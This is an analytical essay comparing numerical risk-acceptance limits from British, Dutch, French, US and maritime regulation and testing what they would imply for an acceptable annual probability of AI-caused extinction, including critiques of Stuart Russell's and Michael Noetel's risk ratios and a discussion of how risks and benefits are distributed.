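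HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this limit on the risk that people had been prepared to tolerate around Canvey Island, on the Thames, where thousands lived near oil and gas installations. So a national standard for disasters comes largely from one unusual place. It isn't obvious that the residents had accepted the risk in any strong sense, since the government made the decisions about the installations and moving house is expensive.

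The British limits on individual risk apply to a person's chance of dying in a year. Koessler and colleagues give the same two figures, 1 in 10,000 and one in a million, for the British nuclear industry, but state them "per plant-year". A reader could take that to mean the yearly chance that a plant kills anyone at all, which would be a much stricter limit. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of it, each person's risk is at the broadly acceptable level, but the plant will cause one death among them every hundred years on average.

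In Britain, numerical limits often matter less in practice than the duty to keep reducing risk. Behrens and Özcan found that quantitative thresholds play a smaller role in British nuclear regulation than in American or French regulation. The British regulator judges each plant individually under the ALARP principle, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable".

### The Netherlands: disasters count for more

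The Dutch limit for individual risk comes from the death rate among children aged 10 to 14, the age group least likely to die. Their risk of dying was about 1 in 10,000 per year. The government decided that a hazardous site should add no more than 1% to that risk, which gives a limit of 1 in a million per year.

The Dutch used the NRC's method with different inputs. They took 1% of the risk to the safest age group, which gave 10 in ten million, while the Americans took 0.1% of the average accident risk, which gave 5 in ten million. These limits differ by only a factor of two. Both governments may have found the point at which an extra risk becomes too small to matter, or officials in both countries may have had a rough answer in mind and chosen a fraction that produced it.

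Under the Dutch F-N line for industrial sites, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people must not exceed 0.001/N², so accidents that kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. An accident with 10 or more deaths is allowed at most once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths at most once in ten million years.

On a line where the allowed frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, N, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 100 times rarer than one that kills 10. A hundred of the smaller accidents would also kill 1,000 people, so each death counts the same in a large accident as in a small one. On the Dutch line, the larger accident must be 10,000 times rarer, so in effect it counts as much as 10,000 of the smaller ones, which would kill 100,000 people.

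One reason to be so averse to disasters is that a town that loses 1,000 people at once may also lose its hospital, its employers and its ability to recover. But it is hard to see why such effects would make each death exactly 100 times worse. The square seems to be a simple way to express strong concern rather than a measurement of it.

### Railways: at least as safe as before

French railways require a new transport system to be, overall, at least as safe as an equivalent existing one, which avoids choosing an absolute level of risk. Engineers call this rule GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). If passengers on an old metro line have a one-in-100-million chance of death per journey, the chance on a driverless replacement may be no higher. Because the comparison is overall, the new line could have more deaths from accidents at the platform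 doors as long as it prevented at least as many elsewhere.

The British aviation authority reasoned similarly when it used the accident record to set a standard for Concorde. This approach is attractive because the public already lives with the old risk and can understand a promise not to increase it. The Federal Railroad Administration's survey compares, as an example, a hydrogen filling station with a petrol station.

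The rule works only if there is something comparable to measure against. The survey rejected this kind of standard for trains that carry or run on natural gas, partly because each railway would first have had to analyse its own reference case. The rule also takes the old level of safety as the standard, whether or not it was good enough. If the old metro was dangerous because its owners had neglected it, the new one could be just as dangerous and still comply.

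### How far do the limits agree?

Limits on individual risk are fairly similar across several industries. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has separate limits for crew, passengers and people ashore. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American standards body, has limits for the land around liquefied natural gas plants. Every figure in the table is one person's yearly chance of death.

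| Who is at risk | Highest permitted risk | Level needing no further reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in Britain (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Ships' crews (IMO) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| The public in Britain (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Ship passengers and people ashore (IMO) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| The public near US gas plants (NFPA) | 1 in 20,000 | 3 in ten million |
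| The public near Dutch industrial sites | 1 in a million | none |
| The public near US reactors (NRC goal, prompt death) | 5 in ten million | none |

The rows are not fully comparable. The NFPA uses its figures to decide what may stand on the land, and at risks between the two levels it allows houses but not schools, hospitals or jails. The IMO makes its upper limits ten times stricter for new ships, presumably because designers can build safety into a new ship more cheaply than owners can add it to an old one. If so, the limits partly reflect what is feasible.

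The loosest upper limit for the public in this table is 200 times the strictest. This ratio overstates the practical difference, because a British operator whose risk is below 1 in 10,000 must still reduce it where practicable. The levels at which regulators stop asking for improvements, including the Dutch and American single limits, are between 3 and 10 in ten million.

Authorities agree much less about accidents that kill many people. The next table shows the highest frequency that each authority permits for such accidents, calculated with formulas from the Federal Railroad Administration's survey.

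| Activity | Formula | 10 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods transport in Britain | 0.1/N | 1 in 100 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| US liquefied natural gas plants | 0.001/N | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Industrial sites in Belgium | 0.01/N² | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 100 million per year |
| Industrial sites in the Netherlands | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in a billion per year |

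The loosest limit is 1,000 times higher than the strictest at 10 deaths and 100,000 times higher at 1,000 deaths. Within Britain, HSE tolerates an accident with 50 or more deaths at most once in 5,000 years, but the limit for dangerous goods transport, from a separate committee, permits one every 500 years.

Part of the difference comes from what each limit covers. The British transport line applies to the communities near roads, railways and ports, while the Dutch line applies to a single site. A region with 100 Dutch sites, each at its limit, could have an accident with 1,000 deaths once in ten million years. That is still 1,000 times rarer than the British line permits.

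Transport rules show why the unit of a limit matters. The Netherlands applies its limit for dangerous goods to each kilometre of route, and Switzerland applies one to each 100 metres of road tunnel. A railway company could double the length of a route, and with it the total risk, without breaking such a limit. The survey recommends setting one limit for the whole route, so that people along a long line count as much as people along a short one.

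Comparing limits on intolerable risk with levels of risk that a regulator can ignore also exaggerates the range. Switzerland calls an accident with 1,000 or more deaths negligible if it happens less than once in 100 billion years, which is ten million times rarer than the British limit for intolerable transport risk. Switzerland's upper limit is once in a billion years, the same as the Dutch one.

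The consultancy DNV GL also found disagreement in a separate report, which the survey cites. It contacted 232 experts and representatives of European governments and industries, and found that EU countries had no consistent way of managing the transport of dangerous goods. DNV GL proposed a common approach but thought it should consist of guidelines rather than rigid rules.

### How a limit gets copied

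The survey's own recommendation shows how a limit set for one industry can be reused in another. The Federal Railroad Administration needed a standard for moving natural gas by rail, which had little accident history. Ehrhart and colleagues recommended accepting an involuntary risk of death below 3 in ten million per year, a number from the NFPA's standard for gas plants.

They said they chose it because a committee of experts had agreed on the standard, its limits were not much higher than other risks the public already accepts, and those limits fell near the middle of the range in other countries. The limits also resembled those of HSE and the IMO, which the survey describes as well respected. The survey rejected economic analysis because it would require putting a value on human life and because a change in economic conditions could make an approved activity unacceptable.

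None of this explains why 3 in ten million is better than 1 or 10 in ten million. If the next regulator also picks a number from the middle of the range, the range will look a little more like a consensus, without any new evidence about what risks people accept.

Ehrhart and colleagues also adapted the limits they borrowed. The NFPA is stricter about schools, hospitals and jails because people there are hard to evacuate. But they noticed that a derailed train could release its gas too quickly for anyone to get away, so they stopped automatically allowing a higher risk for everyone else. A risk above 3 in ten million would need special justification even in an ordinary neighbourhood. Borrowing a limit is much easier to defend when someone has checked whether the reason for it still applies, which is possible only if that reason is known.

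### Agreement or repetition?

The limits were set in different ways. Concorde's limit was based on past performance, and HSE's limit for workers was based on what dangerous industries could achieve. The NRC and the Dutch government compared new risks with ordinary ones, and the survey for the railways relied mostly on limits set by others.

On an optimistic reading, the similar limits reflect social agreement that has been tested. Regulators in different countries started from different evidence and mostly decided that a risk of around one in a million per year is too small to worry about. The limits have also faced outside scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues cite the NRC's goals as an example of public consultation, and any of these regulators could have changed its numbers after an accident. If voters had strongly objected to one in a million, their objections would probably have become known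 within forty years.

A sceptic can reply that matching limits may not reflect independent judgements, because regulators read each other's documents. HSE and the IMO have the same limits for workers and crews, for the public, and for risks that need no further reduction, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If ten regulators copy a limit from an eleventh, it still rests on one judgement. One in a million is also a convenient round number, and few people have a strong opinion about whether it should be two in a million. A lack of protest may mean that the public agrees with the limit, or that hardly anyone has heard of it.

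The limits on individual risk seem to reflect some real agreement. Copying doesn't fully explain their similarity, since the American and Dutch calculations used different death rates and different fractions. Even if officials chose the answer before doing the calculation, they seem to have chosen similar answers. For large accidents, there is no tested agreement to borrow, because the limits differ too much.

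Behrens and Özcan found more agreement about who should be responsible for what. In nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, governments typically decide what counts as safe, companies must prove they meet the standard, and inspectors keep checking. The standards take very different forms. Food regulators limit how much of a pesticide may remain on a vegetable. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms, so they can approve a toxic cancer drug and reject a headache pill with the same side effects. A government could set up similar institutions for AI without adopting any of these industries' numerical limits.

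Several of the limits also stop well short of the worst events that people fear from AI. Belgium doesn't permit activities that could kill more than 1,000 people in one accident, and Hong Kong regards such accidents as unacceptable at any frequency. The Swiss upper limit ends at 10,000 deaths. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's survey, a ban requires a frequency of zero, which may be impossible to prove, and many analysts instead extend the limit line to lower frequencies for larger accidents. For an event that kills a million people, the Dutch formula would give a limit of once in 10¹⁵ years, but the formula was written for accidents at industrial sites.

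## What numbers result when these limits are applied to advanced AI?

The case for borrowing a limit is strongest for the worst possible harm, human extinction. Suppose a regulator would close a chemical plant that had more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a particular woman who lives nearby. An AI system that killed everyone would kill her too. If the chance of that is one in a thousand per year, AI exposes her and everyone else to a thousand times the regulator's limit.

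This consistency argument needs few assumptions. It assumes that killing everyone is at least as bad as killing one person, but it doesn't require deciding how much worse. A regulator who enforces the limit on the chemical plant but not on AI then has to identify a relevant difference between them, such as much larger benefits from AI. But the argument doesn't establish which policy should change. Someone who thinks society is far too cautious about chemical plants could make the policies consistent by relaxing the rules for plants.

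The argument has also reached the news. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The example is vague because it doesn't specify the period or unit to which the risk applies. A one-in-ten chance that a new type of airliner will ever have a fatal crash would be fairly good, but a one-in-ten chance of crashing on today's flight would be appalling. Most attempts to put numbers on the argument have the same problem.

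### Russell's limit for extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, proposed a limit based on nuclear safety in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He took the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown to be one in ten million per year. Because extinction would be worse, he put its acceptable chance at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

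Russell's nuclear figure is 100 times lower than the limit France and Finland set for damage to a reactor core, which is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and 1,000 times lower than the American objective of 1 in 10,000. It is closer to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for a different harm, the chance that an accident promptly kills a particular person living near a reactor, which is 5 in ten million per year.

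Nuclear limits also apply to each reactor separately, whereas an extinction limit has to cover all AI systems worldwide combined, because the risk from any one of them could reach the limit by itself.

Russell does not derive his requirement that extinction be 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, and that factor is small compared with the difference in deaths. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8 million times as many. A regulator who wanted the same number of expected deaths from each would need extinction to be 8 million times rarer, at about one in 80 trillion per year. Russell's adjustment for extinction is therefore lenient, although the meltdown limit he starts from is too strict.

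He has also defended a similar number without mentioning reactors. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He said the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that people would accept a risk closer to one in 100 million per year.

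This second argument doesn't depend on getting the nuclear limits right. However, people live with the risk from asteroids because they have had no choice, so that risk is poor evidence of what they would accept from a company. A new risk equal to the background would also double the total. The American nuclear regulator allowed reactors to add only 0.1% to other accident risks. If the background risk of extinction is one in 100 million per year, the same rule would limit the risk from AI to one in 100 billion per year.

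At a summit in New Delhi, Russell asked governments to set acceptable risk levels for each type of consequence, which would give smaller disasters their own limits (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). He doesn't insist that they adopt his figure.

### How many times too dangerous?

Russell also needs a risk estimate to say how far AI exceeds a limit. Whitworth's article quotes several from the heads of AI companies, including 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These are total probabilities with no date, while Russell's limit is per year.

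Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives ten million, which is 100 times the lower ratio in the interview. Russell's figures make sense if he spread the 10% evenly over a century, which gives 0.1% per year. That is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion, the range he gave. If he thought the whole 10% risk fell within the next ten years, the risk during that decade would be 1% per year and both ratios would be ten times larger.

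In February 2026 he gave a different ratio. According to Mint (2026), he told an audience in New Delhi that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million per year. He said some AI companies put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20%, and that engineers at those companies had told him it was 60 or 70%. "So we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million," he concluded.

This doesn't follow from the numbers he had just given. A probability of 10 to 20% is one to two million times too high against a limit of one in ten million, and 60 to 70% is six to seven million times too high. His ratio does fit a probability of 10 to 50% divided by his own extinction limit of one in 100 million, but that compares a probability for all time with a limit for one year. Spreading the same risk over a century lowers the ratio to between 100,000 and 500,000.

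These corrections change Russell's ratios more than his conclusion. If the limit for a meltdown is 1 in 100,000 per year, as in France and Finland, and the limit for extinction is 10 to 100 times lower, as in Russell's calculation, then the extinction limit is between one in a million and one in ten million per year. A risk of 0.1% per year would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times that limit.

The estimates may also refer to different events. People in the field call their personal estimate p(doom), for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Russell told the audience in New Delhi that AI's creators saw a 25% probability that it would kill every person on Earth. Amodei's 25% was for the broader category of catastrophic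 harm. If one in five of those catastrophes meant extinction, the figure to compare with Russell's limit would be 5%.

Estimates of p(doom) differ by much more than these corrections. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun has called such an outcome a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A ratio calculated from one of these guesses can look precise, but it is no more reliable than the guess.

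### The Australian survey

In the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), 94% of 933 Australians said they expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, led the survey. Its technical report dates from November 2025, according to the university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

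Noetel gives the risk of flying as a 1-in-30-million chance of death per flight, or about 150 deaths per year worldwide. He says expert assessments make AI at least 4,000 times riskier, and that AI experts put the ratio at 30,000. For comparison, he asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day. (He adds that this is one every four hours, which would make six.)

Noetel seems to have converted the risk from AI into expected deaths per year before comparing it with flying. The ratio fits that measure, since multiplying 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000, or about 1,600 a day, enough to fill roughly five large airliners. It can't come from multiplying the odds per flight, because AI has no equivalent of a flight.

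He doesn't show this step, but it can be roughly reconstructed from the figures he quotes. Forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. An average of 600,000 deaths a year for 75 years is 45 million expected deaths. For a 2% chance to produce that average, a catastrophe would have to kill about 2.3 billion people. The same calculation for 12% and a ratio of 30,000 gives 2.8 billion. Both ratios are consistent with a catastrophe that kills around a third of humanity, with the expected deaths averaged over the rest of the century. Averaging over that period avoids the mismatch of periods in Russell's talk in New Delhi. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the ratios would be about 14,000 and 85,000.

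The comparison still depends on whose flying risk is used. At 1 in 30 million per flight, 150 deaths a year correspond to about 4.5 billion passenger journeys, or roughly one journey per person every two years. Someone who flies ten times a year has a 1 in 3 million chance of dying in a crash each year. On Noetel's lower figure, the average person's yearly risk from AI is 600,000 divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 13,000. For that frequent flyer, AI is about 225 times riskier than flying, rather than 4,000 times.

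Changing the industry used for comparison affects the result even more. A risk of 1 in 13,000 per year is just within the British Health and Safety Executive's upper limit for members of the public, 1 in 10,000. The same estimate therefore makes AI 4,000 times too dangerous by the standard of aviation but barely tolerable by a British standard for industry. The large ratio in Noetel's title comes partly from comparing AI with one of the safest activities in the world. Even within the British limit, a regulator would still require the developer to reduce the risk where practicable, and would have to consider that the deaths could all come at once.

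### What did the Australians want?

The survey gives a reason to choose aviation, since 94% of participants expected that standard. However, Noetel does not report the wording of the question, which matters because few people know the numerical risk of flying. Someone could agree that AI should be as safe as flying and mean only that independent inspectors should check it thoroughly. Other answers are compatible with this reading. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe, and nine in ten said their trust would increase with safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

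Other questions asked people whether they would accept a delay in advanced AI in exchange for more safety. Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported delays of as long as 50 years. Someone who supports a 50-year delay may be giving up benefits she would otherwise have lived to see, so these answers are better evidence than answers to a question with no trade-off, like the one psychologists asked members of the League of Women Voters in 1978.

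But the answers show only that most people prefer a 0.5% risk with the delay to a 5% risk without it, not that they find 0.5% acceptable. If 2% corresponds to 4,000 times the risk of flying, 0.5% over the same period still corresponds to 1,000 times. Participants who wanted the delay and nothing further would be accepting a risk far above the limit that the 94% seemed to demand.

About half of the participants said they would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Some of the others may have been unsure. If all the others would accept that risk, at least 44% of participants would accept it and also gave the answer about aviation. By the same conversion, a 1% risk is 2,000 times the risk of flying.

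These participants may rationally expect aviation-level safety from ordinary AI products but accept a larger risk for an enormous benefit. They may also be unable to judge the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.001% risk. Either way, the 94% result is good evidence that Australians want strict regulation of AI, but weak evidence for a particular numerical threshold.

### One event that kills 8 billion people

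Each existing limit can be used to calculate the allowed probability of an event that kills all 8 billion people alive, without starting from an estimate of AI risk. The answers below are simple extrapolations, far outside the range for which regulators wrote their rules. No regulator named here proposes them as policy.

The limit on individual risk is the easiest to convert. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit each person's risk of death to one in a million per year. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. The limit therefore allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year.

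This conversion does not account for how many people would die at once. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths per year. Regulators who adopted the limit were thinking of the people near a particular site, not the whole world.

Limits on societal risk were meant to deal with this problem. The British regulator regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. To extend that limit, suppose that an event that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so that the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths stays the same. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the British accident:

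1 in 5,000 ÷ 160 million = 1 in 800 billion per year, or about 10⁻¹²

Dutch regulators are more averse to large accidents. Koessler and colleagues give the Dutch nuclear limit as 10⁻⁵/N² per year for an accident that kills 10 × N people. For 8 billion deaths, N is 800 million:

10⁻⁵ ÷ (800 million)² = 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year

An event with that yearly probability would happen, on average, once in more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

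The table compares these limits with Russell's proposal and with the British upper limit for a member of the public. The last column uses a 10% chance of extinction over a century, or 0.1% per year, only as an example.

| Limit | Allowed chance of extinction per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit | How far 0.1% per year exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 10 times |
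| Common limit for one person | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 1,000 times |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 80 to 8 | 100,000 to a million times |
| British limit for 50 deaths, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 | 800 million times |
| Dutch line, extended | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁹ times |

The strictest limit is more than a billion billion times lower than the loosest. Even the two extrapolations from accident limits differ by a factor of 80 billion. Requiring AI to meet "the safety standards of other industries" therefore leaves the acceptable risk of extinction largely undefined until someone specifies which standard to use and how to extend it.

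Most of the spread comes from the slope of the F-N line. When the line is extended this far, tiny changes in the slope have large effects. Suppose the British regulator were slightly more averse to disasters and replaced N with N to the power of 1.1. An accident that killed 500 people would then have to be about 13 times rarer than one that killed 50, rather than ten times. Hardly anyone could say which ratio better reflected their values, but at 8 billion deaths the limit would be nearly seven times stricter.

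A 10% chance of extinction over a century exceeds every limit in the table. The most lenient limit is about 1% per century, and the common limit of one in a million per year is equivalent to about 1 in 10,000 per century. Anyone who believes the higher published estimates therefore doesn't need to choose between the limits to conclude that AI exceeds them.

The choice of limit matters most when the estimated risk is low. For example, an estimated extinction risk of one in ten billion per year would be well below Russell's limit but still 80 times too high for the extended British one. Whether anyone could support such an estimate with evidence is a separate question.

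A sceptic could object that limits like these give extinction too much influence over the result. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* contends that almost any sacrifice becomes tolerable when weighed against extinction. The article argues that the calculation should rest on how probable an outcome is, and that severity is a poor guide to probability.

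A disaster doesn't become more likely because it would be worse, and a risk threshold doesn't assume that it does. A regulator who demands a lower probability for a worse harm is judging what to permit, as regulators do for aircraft failures. The objection has more force against the extended limits. At one in 800 billion per year, a regulator might have to forbid any activity for which someone could describe an unlikely route to extinction, because nobody could confidently put the chance of that route below the limit.

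### Irreversibility and future generations

Some people would defend limits stricter than one in 800 billion. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more consequential and irreversible. Extinction is the extreme case of such harm, and counting 8 billion deaths may leave out part of what makes it bad.

Part of the problem is that nobody could learn from an extinction. Aviation became safe over decades as investigators studied crashes and regulators changed the rules. The limit for Concorde's systems relied on the accident record of earlier aircraft. If a limit for extinction turned out too loose, nobody would be left to tighten it. Russell similarly compares a future with superhuman AI to boarding an aeroplane that carries the whole world and never lands. He told Whitworth that the aeroplane would have to work perfectly for ever, without any previous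 trial.

Taken literally, a demand for perfection rules out any numerical limit, including his own, because even a very small yearly risk adds up if it continues forever. Over a million years, a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million adds up to about a 1% chance of extinction, and a yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 63%. A yearly limit that seems low enough over a human lifetime may therefore be far too high over the possible lifetime of the species, unless people expect to reduce the risk later.

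Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Suppose that 8 trillion people would otherwise live in the future, a thousand times as many as are alive now, and that a regulator counts each of their lost lives as a death. The extended British limit would then become about a thousand times stricter, at 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and the extended Dutch limit about a million times stricter.

Many people would reject that way of counting. A person who never exists can't suffer a loss, and preventing a life isn't obviously as bad as ending one. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the difficult normative judgements in setting a threshold. Aviation and nuclear limits don't settle this question, because an ordinary accident has almost no effect on whether future generations exist.

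A regulator could also count the same concern twice. It might adopt the steep Dutch line because large disasters do lasting damage that small ones don't. If it then tightened the limit further because extinction is permanent, it would need to explain which part of that permanence the line didn't already account for.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) applied similar reasoning to physics experiments. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, was responding to a debate about whether a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this wouldn't happen. Two groups also used the survival of the Moon and the rate at which stars explode to calculate upper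 bounds on the risk.

One group's main bound on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was 2 in 100 million. With about 6 billion people alive at the time, that bound was compatible with 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even on tolerant assumptions and with no value placed on future lives. He thought risk aversion and concern for future generations made a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude lower.

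Kent stressed that the physicists had calculated bounds, not estimates. The Moon's survival shows only that the risk can't be above a certain level, and the true risk could be zero. So a bound above 10⁻¹⁵ doesn't show that the collider was too dangerous, but it can't by itself show that the collider was safe enough either.

The physicists had also misjudged their own numbers. One group wrote that its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But the bound was a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, which adds up to about one over that time, so it allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth. The other group at first said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. After Kent objected, it withdrew such judgements and said that it wasn't trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

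Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it. Koessler and colleagues make a similar case for setting AI thresholds in advance. But Kent doubted that everyone would agree on a single figure. He and Russell both looked for a level consistent with how society treats other dangers, yet Kent's proposal to match radiation policy gives a limit at least a million times stricter than Russell's comparison with reactors.

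### Did Arthur Compton set a limit for the end of the world?

The best-known numerical limit on extinction risk comes from the Second World War. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might be hot enough to start a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. If the reaction sustained itself, it could burn the air and perhaps the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who would later lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders.

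In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. According to Buck, he had decided that work should proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. He told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

If Compton did set that limit, it was very loose by the standards above. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounted to around 7,000 expected deaths. The limit applied to a decision to test the bomb, not to a year of operation, and Compton reportedly set it during a war, when he feared Germany might build the bomb first. The public didn't know the bomb existed and had no say in the limit. It would therefore be hard to treat it as a precedent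 for a commercial technology in peacetime.

It isn't clear that the three-in-a-million limit was real. The Los Alamos report on the problem, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, contains no such probability. They calculated that the reaction would die out because it would lose energy faster than it produced it. Kent notes that they acknowledged a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way and recommended further work, but he found nothing in the report from which to derive the figure.

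Kent still thought that Compton had probably made the statement. Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, even though it made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. Kent inferred from this that Compton considered a risk of about three in a million to be roughly the most he could accept.

Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, was more doubtful about the interview itself. Many of Compton's supposed answers repeat passages from his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is uncertain how much of the conversation took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physics group at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When Kent enquired in 2000, Bethe suggested instead, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

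Bethe maintained that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, "not a matter of probabilities." If he was right, the 1945 Trinity test went ahead because physicists had reason to think the catastrophe couldn't happen, so it isn't evidence that anyone found a three-in-a-million chance of extinction acceptable.

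## Why does it matter who gets the benefits?

The usual argument for borrowing a risk level is that people who accept one risk should also accept another that is no larger. In *Fallacies of risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) calls this the "sheer size fallacy". One of his examples is the claim that people have to put up with exposure to a chemical because lightning is more likely to kill them. He replies, in excerpts posted on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog (2013), that nobody has a choice between the chemical and the lightning. The useful comparison is with another chemical that could do the same job.

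Like Fischhoff and his colleagues, Hansson thinks that people usually accept a whole package, including the benefits, rather than a risk alone. A woman who flies to see her grandchildren accepts a small chance of a crash, but she would refuse the same chance if there were no visit. So the argument also needs the premise that X is at least as good a package as Y for the people who have to run the risk, and the size of X isn't enough to establish that.

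Hansson's list of fallacies also includes the converse argument, that people who refuse one risk should refuse any larger one. Campaigners for strict AI limits mostly argue this way, for example when they compare AI with a chemical plant that regulators would close. The argument has the same flaw, since a patient may refuse a one-in-a-million risk from a food colouring and accept a one-in-a-hundred risk from heart surgery without contradicting herself.

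### Three ways to divide the same risk

Suppose that an activity earns £100 million a year for a population of a million people and kills one of them per year on average. The danger and the money can fall on different people:

| Case | Who runs the risk | Who gets the £100 million | Highest individual risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone | Everyone, £100 each | 1 in a million |
| B | 10,000 people | The other 990,000, about £101 each | 1 in 10,000 |
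| C | Everyone | 1,000 owners, £100,000 each | 1 in a million |

A regulator who limits only the total number of deaths, to one expected death a year, would approve all three. A limit on individual risk of one in a million would rule out B, where the people at risk are a hundred times over it. (The British upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, would just allow B, subject to ALARP.)

Neither limit can distinguish A from C, because the risks are identical. If the regulator tightened the individual limit to one in ten million, both would fail. An F-N line wouldn't distinguish them either, because A and C cause the same numbers of deaths with the same frequency. But most people would see a large difference between A and C, because in A everyone gets £100 for a very small risk, while in C 999,000 people run the same risk for nothing and the owners get rich.

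### Winners who could compensate losers

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson writes that the dominant approach in risk analysis treats a risk as acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total harms, with each possible harm weighted by its probability. Google's 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues describe as a very vague risk threshold, were similar. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The principles didn't require that the people at risk get any of the benefits.

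All three cases easily pass this test. If a regulator values a prevented death at £2 million, as in the earlier filter example, the yearly harm comes to £2 million and the gain is fifty times larger.

One justification for comparing totals is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. At £2 million per death, a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is valued at £200. The winners in B could pay £200 to each of the 10,000 people at risk by contributing about £2 each, and would still have £99 each. In C, the owners could pay everyone else £2 and keep about £98,000 each. But the test doesn't require the winners to pay anything, so the people at risk in B may get no compensation.

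*Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole country may exceed the harm to health. The harm falls on the neighbours, who get only a small share of the benefits. Hansson contrasts this with the economists' idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. By that standard, nobody may take money from a rich person to give to a poor one if the rich person objects. Yet risk analysts would let the rich person expose the poor one to danger against her will, provided his gain was large enough. Hansson overstates the contrast somewhat, because many economists also use cost-benefit analysis, which compares totals much as risk analysis does. But his complaint about the factory applies to those economists too.

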